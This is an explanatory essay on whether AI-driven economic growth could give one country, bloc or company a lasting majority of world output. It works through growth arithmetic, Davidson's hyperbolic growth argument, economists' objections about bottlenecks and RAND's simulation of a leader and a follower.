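# Could AI-driven growth give one country a permanent majority of world output?

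## What a permanent majority of world output would mean

No country today produces half of the world's output. The United States comes closest, with about a quarter at current exchange rates. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that one country could come to produce far more than half. Once AI systems can do most of the work that people now do, they argue, economies will grow much faster, and the country ahead in AI could outgrow all the others combined without using war or threats.

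The fullest statement of the claim is *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The essay asks whether the leading country, either the United States or China, could end up with more than 99 per cent of world output "without acting aggressively towards other countries". It tentatively concludes that the country probably could, but only if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. Such a country might then have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to permit complete world domination. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, asks the milder question of whether AI will split the world's economies as the Industrial Revolution did, when the industrialising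 countries left the rest behind. It does not predict that any one country will produce most of the world's output.

Reaching a majority of world output, keeping it and being able to use it against other countries are different things. A country could hold 60 per cent for twenty years and then lose its majority as others caught up. Even if it held 60 per cent permanently, the other countries might be able to defend themselves with the remaining 40 per cent.

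### Output, income and exchange rates

A country's output share is its gross domestic product (GDP) as a fraction of the world total. Regardless of who owns them, producers resident in the country contribute to its GDP, which is the value they add, according to the World Bank definition on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The income share is a country's gross national income as a fraction of the world total. Ownership affects this share because national income counts what residents earn anywhere in the world. World GDP equals world national income because, as Davidson (2021) points out in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, money spent on goods and services becomes somebody's income.

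A single country's output and income can differ, and AI could make the difference large. Suppose that workers in a German factory build robots with instructions from an American AI system, an arrangement that Forethought expects to be common. The value the factory adds is German output. The fee the German firm pays for the AI's services is American output, because the United States has exported a service. If American investors own the factory, its profits are still part of German output, but they are American income. A leader could therefore earn most of the world's income while producing well under half of its output, and the claim that one country will outgrow the rest is about output.

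Comparing countries also means converting their outputs into one currency. At market exchange rates, a haircut in Ohio counts for more than the same haircut in Hunan only because it costs more dollars. Purchasing-power-parity (PPP) rates remove that difference by valuing the same good or service equally everywhere. In the World Bank's *ICP 2021*, which reports a worldwide comparison of prices, North America's share of world output is nearly ten percentage points higher at market rates than at PPP rates.

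| Share of world output, 2026 (per cent) | Market exchange rates | Purchasing-power parity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 15 |
| China | 17 | 20 |
| European Union | 18 | 14 |

These shares are based on the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) October 2025 forecasts. The figures for the United States and the EU come from Statistics Times (2026), and those for China come from Bursa's *Advanced and large emerging economies to dominate world economy rankings in 2026* (2026) and Statistics Times' world ranking (2026). Dividing them by the world totals in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2025) gives the shares. Newer data barely change them. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts the United States at 14.6 per cent and China at 19.6 per cent of world output in 2025 at purchasing-power parity.

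Which basis to use depends on the question. Output at market rates measures what a country can buy abroad, such as chips, companies or land. Output at purchasing-power rates is a better measure of how much it makes, which is what "outproducing" others ought to mean. A country's share at market rates can also jump because its currency has strengthened, even if it makes no more than before.

One step in the argument depends on whether output is measured at market exchange rates or at purchasing-power parity. Forethought holds that the United States and its allies together produce more than half of world output, so they could form a bloc (a group of countries that trade and share technology with one another and act together towards outsiders) and outgrow everyone else. At market rates, they do produce slightly more than half. The United States, the EU and the United Kingdom account for about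 47 per cent, and Japan takes them past 50. At purchasing-power parity, the IMF puts the share of all 43 advanced economies at 39.4 per cent, and adding India's 8.2 per cent brings the total to only 47.6.

### The arithmetic of shares

Let $s$ be the leader's share of world output. The leader's output divided by everyone else's is then $s/(1-s)$. If the leader's output grows at rate $g_L$ and the rest of the world's at $g_R$, with growth compounding continuously, this ratio grows at the difference between the two:

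$$\frac{s(t)}{1-s(t)} = \frac{s(0)}{1-s(0)}\, e^{(g_L-g_R)\,t}$$

A country's share of world output rises only if its economy grows faster than the rest of the world's. If every country grew at 40 per cent a year, the world would change radically, but each country's share would stay the same.

A leading country that starts with 26 per cent of world output, the American share at market exchange rates, produces about 0.35 times as much as the rest of the world combined (0.26/0.74). To reach half of world output, it has to grow by a factor of about 2.85 relative to the rest. To go from half to 99 per cent, it has to grow by a further factor of 99 relative to the rest.

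| Growth gap (percentage points a year) | Years from 26 to 50 per cent | Further years from 50 to 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 460 |
| 5 | 21 | 92 |
| 30 | 3.5 | 15 |

The second stretch takes more than four times as long as the first at any given gap. A near-monopoly of world output is therefore much harder to reach than a majority, unless the gap widens as the leader grows. The time needed also depends on the starting share. A country starting at 15 per cent, the American share at purchasing-power parity, would take 35 years to reach one half with a gap of 5 points and almost 6 years with a gap of 30.

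The formula can also be used to estimate the growth gap behind a past change in share. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that the EU fell from 27 per cent of world output in 1980 to 14 per cent in 2025, figures that are consistent with the purchasing-power basis. An average gap of about 1.8 percentage points a year between growth in the EU and in the rest of the world would produce that fall. Growth gaps within the historical range do reshape the world economy, but they take decades.

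The United States is currently growing more slowly than the rest of the world. According to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), the IMF expected in October 2026 that the American economy would grow by 2.3 per cent that year and the world economy by 3.1 per cent. Excluding the United States, the world figure is about 3.2 per cent, roughly 0.9 points above the American rate. Weighting countries' growth at market exchange rates narrows the gap to about 0.4 points, based on the IMF's growth tables of April 2026. China, by contrast, is gaining ground, with forecast growth of 4.5 per cent in SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026* (2026). These growth rates come during a boom in AI investment. They are little evidence about a world in which AI does most work, but an American majority would require the present trend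 to reverse.

The duration of the leader's growth advantage matters as much as its size. If the leader grows 30 percentage points faster than everyone else, but the others have copied its methods and match its growth after two years, its share stops rising at 39 per cent. If the followers then grow faster than the leader, as poorer countries often have when they adopted methods from abroad, its share falls. A leader with 90 per cent of world output would fall to 50 per cent in 44 years if it grew 5 percentage points more slowly than the rest.

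### How much growth AI might bring

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the work people do. Definitions differ on whether that includes physical work. The Council of Economic Advisers refers to intellectual tasks, whereas the argument in the Forethought essay depends on machines that can also do manual labour. The difference matters because an economy whose machines can design a factory but not build one still needs human workers. Here, "AGI" without qualification has the narrower meaning, which covers only intellectual work.

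Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of world output above 30 per cent a year, a threshold he chose because it is about ten times the average since 1900. At that speed the world economy would double every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. In 2021 he put the probability that AI would cause explosive growth before 2100 at 10 per cent or more. He combined a chance of more than 30 per cent that human-level AI arrives in time with a chance of more than a third that growth then becomes explosive. He also gave a probability of at least 25 per cent to a slowdown in which the world economy doubles only every 50 years or so by 2100.

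Most published estimates are far below this. The Council of Economic Advisers collects nine of them. The lowest is from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise the level of American GDP by 0.9 to 1.6 per cent over ten years. The bank Goldman Sachs expects 7 per cent for the world over the same period. Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, in a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, estimate 20 to 45 per cent for the United States, also over a decade. The last entry, a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, gives a figure of 45 per cent or more, but this is growth per year. Spread over a decade, the top of Aldasoro's range adds less than 4 points to annual growth.

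If the United States gained the whole of Acemoglu's upper estimate and the rest of the world gained nothing, its share of world output would rise from 26 per cent to 26.3. With the top of Aldasoro's range, it would reach about 34 per cent. None of the eight estimates below Hanson's yields a majority, even on the unrealistic assumption that AI helps only one country. If the United States alone grew at Hanson's 45 per cent a year and everyone else grew at 3 per cent, its share would pass one half in about three years. However, Hanson's figure is for the world as a whole and gives no indication of which country would be ahead.

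Hanson's estimate differs from the other eight because he assumes that machines can do every human task, while the others assume that AI replaces only part of human labour. In his scenario, adding machines also adds workers, so a shortage of people no longer holds growth back. The Council leaves that case outside its analysis, but argues that the lowest estimates already look too low, because AI-related investment added 1.3 per cent to American GDP, at an annualised rate, in the first half of 2025. This is weak evidence, because spending on data centres counts towards GDP even if they never make anyone more productive.

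A newer survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), asked economists directly about very capable AI. It collected forecasts for the American economy between October 2025 and February 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title (2026) lists the respondents as 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in each group expected annual growth of 2.5 per cent, somewhat above official projections. In a "rapid" scenario, where by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can help in any home or factory, the economists still forecast growth of only 3.5 per cent. If the United States grew at that rate and the rest of the world gained nothing from AI, an American majority would be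 some 130 years away.

The gap between 3.5 per cent and 45 per cent may not close as AI improves. The experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. The scenario specified what AI could do, but not how widely firms would use it, and the researchers reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and difficulty integrating new systems might delay adoption. Hanson's result follows from an assumption that nobody has yet been able to test. The economists may well be relying too much on a century of steady growth, but one country could gain a majority quickly only if growth were close to Hanson's figure and stayed within that country.

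### What counts as permanent, and what counts as coercion

A country's majority of world output is permanent if it would last even after other countries had obtained all of its technology and further progress added little, a state known as technological maturity. A majority that lasts a century only because the country keeps inventing things first is not permanent. Forethought concedes, against its own argument, that a leader that reaches the limits of technology stops growing and the others catch up. To keep its share after that, the leader would need to hold something the others could not copy, such as raw materials, energy or land.

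Coercion means force, or the threat of force, by one state against another. This narrow definition excludes several kinds of conduct that the targeted countries might well call hostile.

Refusing to sell is the mildest of these methods. A country that keeps its best AI systems at home takes nothing from anyone, but it may leave others much poorer than if it had sold those systems abroad. Export controls go further, because a government forbids its own companies to make sales they want to make, often with the stated aim of holding a rival back. Forethought doubts that a leader could outgrow the world without these measures, and names an extension of existing American controls on AI chips as the most likely route. When a country buys up foreign factories and companies, every seller agrees to the price, but a seller whose business can no longer compete without the buyer's AI is in a weak bargaining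 position.

Threats over trade are harder to classify. In the Forethought essay, a leading country with more than half of world output could credibly threaten to stop trading altogether, and so could accept only deals that left it free to pull further ahead. This involves no military force, so it is not coercion under the narrow definition, although it is plainly pressure. The definition also doesn't cover what happens inside the leading country. In one of the essay's scenarios, a small group seizes power at home and then blocks the sales that American companies would otherwise make. The country's rise would have started with a coup, even though it might never threaten a foreign state.

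## The argument that the largest economy outgrows the rest

If countries' growth rates differed only as much as they have in the past, a leading country would need decades to reach a majority of world output. In the Forethought essay, Tom Davidson gives a reason why the gap in growth rates might widen by itself. Today an economy can use its output to build more machines but not to add more people, so the size of the workforce limits growth. Once AI and robots can do all human work, both physical and intellectual, an economy can expand its workforce by building more of them, and the extra output they produce can fund still more. If this loop makes an economy grow faster as it gets larger, the largest economy will grow fastest and its lead will increase every year.

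### How size could set the rate of growth

Under ordinary exponential growth, size makes no difference, and economies that grow at the same rate keep their shares. Davidson's alternative is hyperbolic growth, a kind of superexponential growth (growth whose rate itself keeps rising):

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = kY^2$$

Here $Y$ is output, $dY/dt$ is the output added per year, and $k$ is a constant for how strongly output feeds back into growth. Dividing both sides by $Y$ gives the growth rate, $kY$, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The equation also means that $1/Y$ falls by the same amount $k$ every year. Starting from output $Y_0$, that gives

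$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

When $t$ reaches $1/(kY_0)$, the denominator is zero and output is infinite. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the formula can only describe growth until it meets some limit.

Take a leader with an output of 30, a follower with 20, and $k$ equal to 0.001 a year.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's growth (per cent a year) | Follower's growth (per cent a year) | Leader's share of the total (per cent) |
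|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 3 | 2 | 60 |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 69 |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 30 | 5 | 86 |
| 33 | 3,000 | 59 | 300 | 5.9 | 98 |

The follower in this example loses ground even though its growth nearly triples. It is on the same curve as the leader, about 17 years behind, and that lag leaves it with a smaller fraction of the leader's output as growth speeds up. Davidson uses this to show that the leader doesn't need anything like infinite growth to dominate. If it starts 50 per cent larger than the follower and both grow at 3 per cent, it is 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large as the follower and has over 99 per cent of their combined output.

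The lag stays at 14 years only if the follower has to make every discovery itself. The equation leaves out copying, which Davidson regards as the most serious objection to his argument.

### What must hold for growth to accelerate

Growth speeds up with size only if there are increasing returns, meaning that doubling all inputs more than doubles output. Doubling the number of factories and workers might only double the number of goods. But twice as many researchers also find better methods, which every factory can use at once.

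Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate how strong these returns have to be. They use an estimate that 1 per cent more research effort in the American economy eventually raises productivity by about 0.32 per cent. The gain is well below 1 per cent because ideas get harder to find. Growth then accelerates as long as 1 per cent more of everything that output can buy (machines, computers and AI workers) raises production by more than 0.68 per cent. If doubling these inputs doubles output, 1 per cent more of them raises production by 1 per cent, which is well above that threshold.

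However, growth can accelerate much more gently than in Davidson's equation. He raises output to the power of 2, but the figures used by Erdil and Besiroglu imply an exponent of at most about 1.3. With an exponent of 1.3, and the leader again starting at 3 per cent growth, the leader in the example has 63 per cent of total output after 30 years instead of 86 per cent, and takes about 91 years to reach 86 per cent. AI that raised growth from the outset would shorten that time, but the speed of the divergence depends heavily on the exponent, which Davidson chose for illustration.

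Explosive growth is possible even without increasing returns. Erdil and Besiroglu also describe an economy with no technological progress in which AI workers are cheap to build. They put the cost of an AI that replaces one person at about $15,000, based on hardware prices at the time and a rough estimate of how much computation the human brain does. At that cost, an economy that saved a fifth of its output could grow by more than 30 per cent a year. But this growth settles at a steady rate that does not depend on the economy's size, so two countries with the same technology and saving rate would keep their shares of world output.

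The largest economy outgrows the rest only if its growth depends on its own size. That dependence comes from research, and other countries can copy the results.

The argument also requires machines to replace physical labour. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025), a short preprint, assumes that a robot needs ten million times as much computation to replace an hour of physical work as an AI system needs to replace an hour of intellectual work. In its numerical example, AI takes over intellectual work after 11.5 years and physical work only after 92. The inputs are rough guesses, so the dates are unreliable. But if physical work is automated long after intellectual work, growth in the meantime still depends partly on the number of human workers, which a country cannot increase by spending more of its output.

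The remaining condition concerns fixed inputs such as land and energy. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, buildings and towns cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and sunlight delivers about a thousand times the energy that people use. Even if every extra unit of output needed extra land, the world economy could grow roughly a hundredfold, or for about 18 years at 30 per cent a year. They conclude that fixed inputs are unlikely to prevent explosive growth. A single country has less room, because to go from 26 to 99 per cent of world output while the others stood still, it would have to grow about 280-fold on its own territory. It would run out of land before then unless it learned to use land more efficiently or had far more empty space than the average country.

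### The economists' objection: weak links

Economists who expect much slower growth argue mainly that some tasks will be hard to automate and will hold back the rest of the economy. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls these tasks weak links. In its model every task is essential, so even if the economy could do all tasks but one in infinite amounts, total output would be limited by how much of the remaining task it could do. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but this has not made anyone 100 million times more productive.

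Jones and Tonetti fit their model to American data since 1950 and project it forward. If AI continues the past pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. Jones and Tonetti call these results preliminary. They dated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines took over and when, a step they call heroic. As in Davidson's model, automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. They disagree with him mainly about how long it will take to automate the last human tasks.

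How much those tasks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how readily the economy can replace one task with another. Call it $\sigma$, and let $f$ be the fraction of tasks that only people can do. If AI supplies unlimited amounts of everything else, and people all move into the tasks that remain, a formula from Erdil and Besiroglu can be rewritten to show that output rises by a factor of

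$$\left(\frac{1}{f}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

| Tasks left to people | $\sigma$ = 1/3 | $\sigma$ = 1/2 | $\sigma$ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2.8 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 per cent | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 per cent | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Much of the disagreement comes from small differences in the assumed elasticity. The economist Benjamin Jones, in a review of Davidson's 2021 report, calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50 per cent. Davidson replied that a standard elasticity of two thirds gives a fourfold rise, even if nobody changes jobs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats human checking of AI's work as the last weak link, and argues that it would prevent runaway growth even if only 1 per cent of tasks needed it. Under the formula, this is eventually true, but at an elasticity of one half the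 limit would take hold only after output had risen ten-thousandfold.

The table overstates what AI could do soon. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware when they wrote could have run perhaps 100 million simulated workers, which is far from unlimited. The published elasticities they rely on, from 0.45 to 0.87, also reflect how American firms have substituted machines for workers so far, and may not hold in an economy where machines do nine tenths of the work.

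A large one-off rise in output could matter as much as accelerating growth in determining whether one country outgrows the rest. If the leading economy multiplied its output a hundredfold before any other country did, its share of world output would rise from 26 per cent to 97 per cent. It would keep that share only until the others had automated the same tasks.

Benjamin Jones had two further doubts. The first was that experiments take time, so an AI that needed a larger particle collider to test its theories would have to wait for someone to build it. The second was that doctors, lawyers and the owners of old equipment would try to block the machines that made them redundant. Davidson answered that political resistance would not stop explosive growth permanently. If one region allowed full automation, its output would grow explosively, and it would come to dominate world output unless the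 others followed.

That is an early form of his later argument, and it is a good reply to the point about politics, since resistance abroad would help whichever country did not resist. It doesn't address slow experiments, which would also hold back the leader and give followers time to catch up. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a newer growth model by Davidson and colleagues, in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

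### Trade and the 50 per cent threshold

The hyperbolic equation treats each country as self-contained, but Davidson accepts that if two countries trade extensively, their growth depends on their combined size. The largest trading bloc therefore grows fastest. A United States with 25 per cent of world output could not outgrow the rest of the world by itself, because the other countries could form a bloc with 75 per cent and grow faster. Forethought therefore sets the threshold at more than half of world output. A country or bloc that starts with that share can stop trading with the rest and still outgrow them.

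Davidson also doubts that the United States could use trade to raise its share of world output from 25 per cent to over 50. Its threat to stop trading would be weak, since on its own its share would shrink towards zero. The obvious bargain would leave every country's share unchanged, and a century of trade has not given the United States a majority. He expects an AI lead to take it past 50 per cent instead, by analogy with Britain's rise in the Industrial Revolution.

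The equation contains no such threshold. If countries keep to themselves, the leader only has to be larger than each of the others. Suppose that a leader produces 25 out of a world total of 100, five other countries produce 15 each, and $k$ is again 0.001. If all six keep to themselves, after 39 years the leader produces 1,000 and the other five produce about 180 between them, so the leader has 85 per cent of world output. The outcome depends on whether the other five act as one economy. If they pool everything and grow like a single economy of 75, after 13 years they produce 3,000 and the leader produces 37, about 1 per cent of world output.

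With partial pooling, each outsider's growth depends on its own output plus a fraction $\theta$ of the other four outsiders' output. Its growth rate is then $k \times 15(1+4\theta)$, against $k \times 25$ for the leader, so the leader pulls ahead if $\theta$ is less than one sixth. The share a leader needs therefore lies between that of its largest single rival and one half, depending on how closely the others cooperate. It needs half of world output if its rivals pool fully, which would require China, the EU, India and Japan to exchange chips, machines and research about as freely as American states do. Otherwise it may need a good deal less.

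The threshold also depends on every country having the same $k$, meaning equally good AI. Davidson acknowledges this about his toy example, in which the whole world gets the technology at the same moment. More generally, the leader pulls ahead of a united rest of the world if its $k$ multiplied by its output exceeds the same product for the rest. A leader with 25 per cent of world output would match the other 75 if better AI made its $k$ three times theirs. Even a leader with 60 per cent would lose ground if the others' $k$ were more than one and a half times its own.

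### The price of separation

A country that stops trading has to do without what others make. This could badly hurt its chipmaking, because the essential steps take place in many countries and the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making the machines. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and could then outgrow the rest. It might also withdraw from trade gradually, or only threaten to withdraw. Forethought adds that fast growth makes the loss brief. An economy that doubles every year recovers from a threefold fall in about 19 months, compared with 37 years at 3 per cent growth.

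This reply works only if output falls by about the same proportion on both sides. A leader that produces 60 out of 100 loses its majority if its output falls by two-thirds while the others' output falls by half, since each side then produces 20. This would be quite possible if the outsiders included the countries with the scarcest machines.

Separating from the other economies would also slow the leader's growth, and Davidson's equation implies a larger slowdown than his discussion suggests. With free trade, $k$ at 0.001 and a world economy of 100, every economy grows at 10 per cent at first, and the leader keeps 60 per cent of the total. If the leader separates, its growth drops to 6 per cent and that of the others to 4. After nine years of separation, it produces 130, or 68 per cent of a world total of 193. With trade, it would have produced 600, or 60 per cent of 1,000.

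Davidson accepts that blocking trade makes the leader poorer in the short run. He suggests that the leader might still end up richer if it holds a larger share of world output by the time that output levels off, though he says continued trade might raise the final level for everyone. A government would have little reason to block trade if it wanted its citizens to be rich, but it might do so anyway if it cared about its rank among nations, especially if it expected the slowdown to last only weeks.

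### Whether the winning majority would divide again

If 51 of 100 equal parties can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Parties who foresaw this might refuse to join at the start. Forethought gives several reasons why they might go ahead anyway. Some people take such risks, as coup plotters do. A common ideology, such as democracy, might hold the winners together, with no equivalent to unite a smaller group among them. AI might make it possible to enforce a promise never to split. And if the winner is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away.

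Davidson finds ideology and government power the most convincing of these. But government power protects only a single country, and the bloc he has in mind has no common government. By his rounded figures, the United States contributes 25 points to it, and the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia together contribute 25.5. Once the outsiders had dwindled, the United States would hold almost exactly half of what was left. Its allies would then be in much the same position as the outsiders had been, with only a shared ideology to protect them. They would have good reason to ask for guarantees before giving up their other trading partners.

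### Could a single company do it?

In an appendix, Forethought applies the argument to one AI company. The company first gains a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps because it automates its research before anyone else and then buys most of the world's computing power. That gives it nearly all of the world's intellectual labour, adjusted for quality. It must then acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before a rival catches up.

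Davidson values the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, or four times annual world output, so the company could never buy half of it and would have to build machines that build more machines. He assumes, in what he admits is a generous scenario, that the company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If that capital doubles every month, the company ends with $512 trillion.

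| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months ($ trillion) | Share of all capital (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 512 | 56 |
| 2 months | 23 | 5 |
| 3 months | 8 | 2 |
| 12 months | 1.7 | 0.4 |

These shares leave everyone else's capital at $400 trillion. The plan succeeds only if the company's capital doubles about once a month, but Davidson estimates that doubling would take about a year just after AGI. At that pace, the company would need to keep its monopoly for nearly nine years. He originally thought the scenario was unlikely for this reason.

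The scenario also departs from the idea that the largest economy grows fastest, because the company starts with one four-hundredth of its rivals' capital and can win only through far better technology. It has one advantage over a country because a single firm can refuse sales that would help others copy its technology, whereas competing firms in the same country would go on selling. Governments would probably step in well before a private firm owned half of the world's factories, but Davidson's calculation assumes they don't.

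In a later note on the essay, Davidson writes that the starting point should be the AI that exists after a software intelligence explosion, rather than the first AGI. In such an explosion, AI systems improve AI software in a burst of progress. The resulting AI might design machines that double much faster, so he considers the scenario more plausible than before, though he gives no new probability.

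Whether that burst would happen depends on the returns to AI research, meaning how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if the figure is above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 and calculates that, after full automation and without other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. It also concludes that automation has not yet raised research productivity enough to start an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes shortages that could stall an explosion, including shortages of computing power for experiments and of people with good research judgement. Even if no shortage stalled it, the company would still have to double its factories every month, and better software does not remove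 the time it takes to mine metal, pour concrete and test a new machine.

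## RAND's simulation of a leader and a follower

Davidson's growth equation leaves out copying, but a model from RAND, an American policy research organisation, includes it. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulates a leading bloc and a following bloc, where the leader's advantages tend to fade as the follower learns from it. He looks for conditions under which other forces widen the lead faster than copying closes it. He calls the result a decisive economic advantage, meaning that feedback within the economy keeps widening an early lead until no policy open to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter. He adds that such an advantage does not by itself let the leader coerce anyone.

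### The gaps and what moves them

The model tracks four gaps between the blocs. Technology ($\Delta x$) is how much a unit of labour produces, whether a person or an AI system does the work. Deployment ($\Delta z$) is how much AI adds to the labour of each person. Hardware ($\Delta h$) covers the chips, data centres and energy that AI runs on, and capital ($\Delta\kappa$) covers other machines and buildings. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means parity, 0.69 a twofold lead and 4.6 a hundredfold lead. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so repeated doubling takes a ratio of 2 to 4, then 16, then 256.

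The gap in income per person follows from the others:

$$\Delta y = 0.3\,\Delta\kappa + 0.7\,(\Delta x + \Delta z)$$

Three equations give the yearly change in technology, deployment and hardware:

$$\frac{d\Delta x}{dt} = \phi + \lambda_x\,\Delta x + \beta\,\min(\Delta z, \Delta h)$$

$$\frac{d\Delta z}{dt} = \xi + \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z\,\Delta z - \tau\,\max(\Delta z - \Delta h,\ 0)$$

$$\frac{d\Delta h}{dt} = \psi + \mu\,\Delta y + \lambda_h\,\Delta h$$

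| Parameter | What it does | Range |
|---|---|---|
| $\phi$, $\xi$, $\psi$ | Give the leader a head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| $\lambda_x$ | Closes the technology gap if negative, widens it if positive | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| $\lambda_z$ | Closes the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| $\lambda_h$ | Closes the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| $\beta$ | Turns experience from deployment into better technology | 0 to 1 |
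| $\rho$ | Turns better technology into more deployment | 0 to 1 |
| $\tau$ | Holds deployment back when hardware is scarce | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| $\mu$ | Turns higher income into more hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The model represents copying mainly through $\lambda_x$. With $\lambda_x$ at −0.14, the technology gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. When $\lambda_x$ is positive, better AI helps to build still better AI, so the gap compounds. The range for $\mu$ corresponds to spending between about 0.3 and 10 per cent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, and Sytsma compares the upper figure to a wartime effort.

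The simulation models capital in two ways. In the fast version, capital adjusts immediately to differences in productivity, and the income gap is $\Delta x + \Delta z$ as long as hardware is plentiful. In the slow version, the capital gap moves only 7 to 12 per cent of the way towards the income gap each year. Slow adjustment delays the leader's gains but cannot stop a technology lead that is already self-reinforcing.

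These equations don't include the size of the two economies. The more advanced economy grows faster even if it is small, whereas in Davidson's argument the largest economy grows fastest. But each bloc's share of total income also depends on its population. If the blocs have equal populations, any lead in income per person gives the leader a majority, and a hundredfold lead gives it 99 per cent. A leader with 4 per cent of the world's people, roughly the American figure, would need a 24-fold lead to reach half of world income. With a hundredfold lead it would have about 81 per cent.

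### When a lead widens without self-improving AI

Suppose that the head start is over and that $\lambda_x$ is negative, so copying closes the technology gap. The lead can still widen if technology and deployment support each other strongly enough. While hardware is plentiful, the technology gap grows if $\beta\,\Delta z$ exceeds what copying takes away, which requires $\Delta z/\Delta x$ to be above $|\lambda_x|/\beta$. The deployment gap grows if the same ratio is below $\rho/|\lambda_z|$. Some ratio satisfies both requirements only if

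$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

The left side is the strength of the loop from deployment to technology and back, which Sytsma calls the development flywheel. The right side is how fast the two gaps close on their own.

Hardware becomes scarce in the model when the leader's lead in deployment exceeds its lead in hardware. Extra demand for AI then teaches the leader nothing, because only systems that actually run produce experience. The loop has to pass through investment: higher income buys hardware, hardware allows more deployment, and deployment improves technology, which raises income again. With fast capital, the lead widens if

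$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu)$$

This is a harder test, because $\mu$ is at most 0.1 while $\rho$ can be as high as 1. In Sytsma's illustrative "stable gap" case, all three gaps close at 0.15 a year, with $\beta$ at 0.2, $\rho$ at 0.4 and $\mu$ at 0.05. In his "development flywheel" case, the gaps close faster, at 0.2 a year, but $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.9 and $\mu$ is 0.1.

| Case | Plentiful hardware: $\beta\rho$ against $\lambda_x\lambda_z$ | Scarce hardware: $\beta\mu$ against $\lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu)$ |
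|---|---|---|
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225: widens | 0.01 against 0.015: closes |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04: widens | 0.09 against 0.02: widens |

The "stable gap" is stable only because hardware runs short. With plentiful hardware, the technology and deployment gaps between leader and follower would double about every five years on the logarithmic scale. But the hardware gap grows more slowly than the deployment gap, so the leader soon runs into the shortage and its lead starts to close. The lead then halves about every 32 years, so a follower could spend a generation behind in a world that counts as converging in the model.

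In the flywheel case, scarce hardware slows the leader but doesn't stop it. The gap doubles about once a year with plentiful hardware and about every four and a half years with scarce hardware. Even at the slower rate, a twofold lead becomes a 256-fold lead in under 14 years. A chip shortage can protect the follower or entrench the leader, depending on how much of its extra income the leader puts into hardware and how much it learns from using that hardware.

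### The simulations

Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges above, with every value in a range equally likely. He ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time. The runs cover fast and slow capital, and head starts that last 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before fading.

About 21 per cent of the runs converged. Just over half (2,024 runs) reached a hundredfold income gap by year 20. To open a gap that large from parity, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. The remaining 28 per cent counted as diverging but stayed below a hundredfold gap. Their average income ratio after 20 years was only 1.3, so a run can count as diverging even when the leader's advantage is modest.

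A longer head start produces more extreme outcomes. With fast capital, 46 per cent of runs reached a hundredfold gap after a three-month head start and 62 per cent after a two-year one. The share that converged stayed near 20 per cent because, in the model's equations, the head start sets the size of the initial gap, while the other parameters determine whether it eventually grows or shrinks. At the top of the range, a two-year head start is enough for a sevenfold lead in technology alone.

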